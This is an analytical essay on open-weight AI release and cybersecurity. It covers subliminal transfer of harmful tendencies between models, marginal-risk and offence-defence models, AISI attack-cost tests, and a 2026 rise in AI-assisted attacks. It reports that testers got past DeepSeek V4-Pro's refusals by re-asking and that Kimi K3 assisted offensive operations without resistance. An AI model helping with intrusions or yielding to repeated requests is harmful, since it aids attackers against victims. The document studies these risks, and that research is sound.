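When a provider corrects a hosted model, every customer gets the new version, along with any side effects. A correction to an open-weight model doesn't reach existing copies, and models that others have built from the faulty one pose a further problem.

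Suppose a shipping firm fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to handle its purchasing, and Z.ai later publishes a version that follows instructions more reliably. The firm can't install the correction like an OpenSSL update, because its own training has changed the weights. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test everything again, which requires the original training examples and someone who knows how to use them. It could instead try adding the difference between Z.ai's old and new weights to its own model, but it would have to test the result just as thoroughly. If the fault rarely causes problems, the firm may do neither.

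Faults can also pass to a new model through training data. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and Rager and colleagues found that this model, too, gave censored replies in line with the Chinese government's position. Filtering the answers before training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to favour owls, had it produce only sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to favour owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so it is most likely to matter among models derived from the same parent.

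Closed models can inherit faults from their predecessors too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones, though it doesn't measure this effect. The developer of a closed model at least knows which earlier models it came from. Casper and colleagues describe open models as being modified and redistributed many times, often in different countries. Anyone involved can introduce a fault, so it is hard to establish who is responsible.

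Researchers could measure how far a repair spreads. They could choose a fault that a developer had corrected, test the model's derivatives for it, and test them again six months later. Many derivatives can be found through Hugging Face, where their pages often list the original model. This would miss private copies, but it would begin to provide the kind of evidence for models that Li and Paxson's records of fixes provided for open source code.

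## What attackers gain from the same release

A model that helps a hospital read its logs can also help the gang that broke in. The fourth premise of the case for open models is that responders still gain more from a release than attackers do, even after accounting for the loss of control over the model. Testing this premise requires comparing what each side can do with the release to what it could have done without it. Counting the attacks made with open models is not enough, because some of the attackers would have managed with another tool, and the same is true of defenders.

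### When publishing helps defenders more

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would soon build their own models, that defenders needed something to study, and that secrecy would not protect anyone for long. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI.

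Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. A foreign intelligence service may not need the help, and a petty fraudster may not know what to do with it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves, while model weights help people who could not afford to train a model.

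Like attackers, defenders gain only from knowledge they lacked and can use. Enough of them must also work on a solution, an effective solution must exist, and it must reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. The conditions are harder to meet in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

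Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because AI imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud works because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update will change that. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms. If the detector is public, attackers can also test their fakes against it and use only the ones it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

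This reasoning applies less well to hacking than to fraud. An agent that breaks into a server mostly uses software flaws and carelessly stored passwords, and the server's owner can fix both. But each fix removes one weakness, while an attacker with the model's weights can keep searching for others. Unlike a published flaw, which gives defenders something specific to repair, a published model gives both sides a tool for finding flaws and leaves defenders with all the repairs to do.

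### Measuring risk against what attackers already have

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose counting only marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
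3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six shows by itself that open models increased the risk, though this doesn't make those studies wrong.

Not every release is acceptable under the rule. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images, because people could adapt the models to depict a particular person. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for that, defenders could use the models too, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded at it with an open model.

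The low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. That assumption was less certain by 2026. Lawfare describes freely available models as now "extremely useful" for organising attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning in September from Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a server, but a hospital's defensive agent might shut down a ward by wrongly disconnecting one.

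The estimate of added risk also depends on what a release is compared with. Suppose five companies each release an open model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little, although the five together have given attackers a much better tool. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to ignore the chance that someone else will publish the same thing, and to choose what they would want the whole field to do. Marginal risk is a suitable measure for a decision about one model, but the premise is about open release in general, so judging it requires counting the combined effect of all five. However, no single developer can decide for the whole field, and an American company that keeps its weights private does not stop Moonshot from publishing.

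### Commey's model of who gets delayed

Keeping a model closed delays only attackers who can't get something equally good another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this with three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can steal weights, copy a hosted model by training on its answers, buy resold access or use a foreign model. Opportunists attack only if it takes little money and effort. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer maintainers, who often have fewer alternatives to a closed model than skilled attackers do.

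If the developer withholds the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. A group that has not yet found one is equally likely to do so in any given week, however long it has waited. The average wait is 1/λ years, where λ is the rate at which the group finds a substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

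If the developer releases the weights, everyone gets the model at once. By time *t*, the release has made a difference only to those who would otherwise still be waiting for the model. It therefore adds *q*·e^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is the model's usefulness to that group. The results after one year, with *q* set to 1 for everyone, are as follows.

| Group | Rate λ | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What the release adds |
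|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from the release than skilled attackers because they would have waited longer for a substitute. Advocates of open models often make this argument, but it depends on how quickly each group finds substitutes and how useful the model is to them. If skilled attackers found substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders quickly (λ = 1.5), the release would add 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders. Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to skilled attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which brings their gains closer together, at 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for the defenders.

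Opportunists gain the most capability, but they may do less damage per unit of it. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a skilled attacker's. With *q* at 1, the defenders' lead is then worth 0.11. The opportunists gain nearly 1, so they cancel this lead if they do about 11% as much harm per unit as skilled attackers. This calculation excludes any harm from being unable to recall the weights. Nobody knows the true percentage, and the result would be different at 2% than at 40%.

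The opportunists' gain of nearly 1 also depends on no other developer releasing a comparable open model. If one appears after six months on average, the opportunists' rate is 2, and the first release adds 0.61 to their capability after three months but only 0.14 after a year. Because open models are a few months behind closed ones, a single company that withholds its weights delays opportunists by months rather than years, and the delay is valuable only if defenders use it.

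### A head start for defenders

A developer can give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. The defenders benefit only once they have turned access into protection, for instance by finding a flaw, writing the patch and installing it. They also have to finish before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance that they manage this is

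μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat skilled attackers in a race with no time limit. The rest is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends.

| Defenders' rate μ | Attackers' rate λ | Head start τ | Chance that defenders are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | One year | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Six months | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Eleven days | 0.07 |
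| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 0.11 |

The first three rows use Commey's baseline rates, at which defenders take just under five months on average. In the last row, defenders take two years and attackers need three months to find a substitute. Even an unlimited head start would give these defenders only a one in nine chance of finishing first, so a developer would do better to help defenders work faster.

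Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing its weights. Anyone could use the service, but even if Moonshot had reserved it for defenders, few could have finished preparing before the weights were out. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version.

Mozilla's use of the restricted Mythos Preview to repair Firefox is the nearest thing to evidence that early access works. Mozilla has the staff to handle the findings and can send updates straight to its users, so its rate μ was probably high. The rate is much lower for a hospital that has to test each update against its medical equipment. If repair is now the main limit, as Pesoli and colleagues argue, giving defenders a model without more staff may only lengthen the queue of repairs.

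Early access also leaves most people out. In Commey's baseline, the selected defenders have less than half the combined reach of all defenders. A public body could extend that reach by passing findings on. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to check flaws found by AI and pass them to government and critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle had begun taking reports, but the announcement gave no figures for repairs.

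Researchers could measure what Mozilla's head start achieved by running later open-weight models on the old Firefox code and counting how many of the bugs Mozilla fixed those models find. Attackers might have used the same models to find those bugs if Mozilla had not fixed them first.

### How often each release policy wins

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model hosted or vets its users. Under a defender-first release, selected defenders get the model early and everyone gets the weights later. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards that users can remove or with hardly any. Each policy's score is its general benefits minus both the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

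Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, first within a reference set of ranges and again within wider ones.

| Policy | Share of wins, reference ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

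Commey stresses that these shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. They also depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Controlled access was the best option in only 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges, but it nearly matched the leading option with wide ones. Within the reference ranges, it was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Open weights with safeguards did best where wider participation by defenders added a lot of protection.

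The general benefits also strongly affect the ranking. Many of them, such as competition and the freedom to change suppliers, have little to do with incidents, though privacy and local control do help responders. At the baseline, Commey sets the general benefits about four times as high for open weights with safeguards as for controlled access. The modelled harm from attacks is almost the same under both policies (1.70 and 1.69 in the model's units). Without the extra general benefits, controlled access would move from third place to first. The baseline therefore gives little support to the claim that open release makes society safer from attacks, even though open weights score well overall.

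Another influential assumption is that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Commey is right that a safeguard can deter a casual user even if an expert can remove it. But opportunists can get thousands of models online whose refusals somebody else has already removed. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, controlled access would beat open weights with safeguards if the safeguards deterred less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse.

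### Six quantities nobody has measured

All of these inputs are illustrative, and Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

1. How long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long defenders of different kinds take to get one they can lawfully use, and what it costs them.
3. How long it takes to turn access to a model into tested protection that is running on real systems.
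4. How many attackers only a public release enables, and how much harm they do.
5. How much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection.
6. How often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether the evidence can stay with the defender.

Published figures only partly answer some of these questions. The gap between open and closed models shows when a comparable open model came out, but a gang may have stolen access to a closed model earlier, or may not have learned to use the open one until much later. The refusal rates from the student competition show how often older models refused defenders, but not how long a victim would wait for an exception.

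Some of the measurements would be fairly easy. Model providers could publish how often they refuse incident responders and how quickly they grant exceptions. Developers that offer early access could record when each recipient installed its first repair. Measuring how long attackers take to find substitutes is much harder, since they have no reason to report it. Seized computers and chat logs might provide partial data, but only on the gangs that police catch, which are probably not the most skilled.

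### What an attack with an open model costs

AISI's runs on its simulated company network give some idea of what an attack costs. A run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

But DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far into the network, and did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. Seventy attempts help if the model fails by bad luck rather than because it cannot get past a certain step. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models solved every time. On those, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The open models are therefore cheaper for work they can do reliably.

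These prices are for the developers' hosted services. AISI did not estimate what an attacker would pay to self-host the model and avoid being monitored. It also left out the attacker's time and the cost of first getting into the target's network.

Defenders get the same low prices, so any advantage attackers gain from cheap models comes from differences in the work. An attacker can try a thousand companies and ignore the 990 attempts that fail, but a cheaper model saves little of the labour defenders need to deal with every serious alert and test each patch before installing it.

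DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without resistance, though it was well behind the leading American models. If open models' safeguards are this weak, 62% looks like a generous estimate of how much opportunistic hacking they deter.

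### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, defenders seemed to be using AI more visibly than attackers. In September Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

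On 24 November the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model carry out an attack. Security testers originally used these frameworks for authorised break-ins. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were also following the rise.

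The announcement may be consistent with what officials said three weeks earlier. They were describing exploitation in general, and AI-assisted attacks can increase without changing the total much. Victims may also take weeks to discover and report an intrusion.

The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller sells access to a hosted model, often through accounts in other people's names, and could do so even if no developer had published model weights. Martin's account doesn't include how many attackers used each. The report is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have increased, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from open models.

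Even a breakdown would not measure marginal risk, because an attacker who loses one route may take the other. The rate of attacks after a provider shuts down a large reseller would be more informative. If attacks with the same framework continued at the same rate, resold access was probably easy to replace, perhaps with open models. If they fell for months, open models were probably a poor substitute.

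### Two replies to the warning

One reply is that these attacks are not new. The NCSC itself says the weaknesses are old and the frameworks contain no tools a typical attacker would lack. Figures collected by Pesoli and colleagues also suggest that attackers often have simpler ways in than finding new flaws. Verizon's 2025 report found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with stolen or misused credentials. The security firm Mandiant put exploitation higher, at 33% of the intrusions whose starting point it could identify.

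This is good evidence that models have not yet given attackers abilities that defenders don't know how to counter. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the models do. A burglar who tries every door in a city uses no new technique but burgles more homes. According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. If more attackers can now afford to look, the marginal risk has increased even though each attack is ordinary.

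The other reply is that organisations can protect themselves. The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks also create a lot of suspicious traffic, so a victim that monitors its network can easily detect them, though later versions may create less. This makes the danger from today's open models look manageable, because an effective solution, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, exists.

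That solution is hard to get to everyone who needs it. A change to one company's website protects all its users at once, but good practice requires thousands of organisations to install patches, cancel old passwords and watch their alerts. Many were not doing this before AI agents arrived, and the NCSC's warning does not give them more staff. Over time the attacks may push some of them to start, but only after break-ins have happened.

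If good security practice stops nearly all these attacks, it also reduces what defenders gain from open models, because an organisation that keeps intruders out has no intrusion to analyse. When defences fail, an open-weight model can help work out what the intruder took, but only if the victim has the logs, machines and staff to use it. A dental practice that never cancelled a former employee's password probably has none of these, and the same release makes that password easier for an attacker to find.
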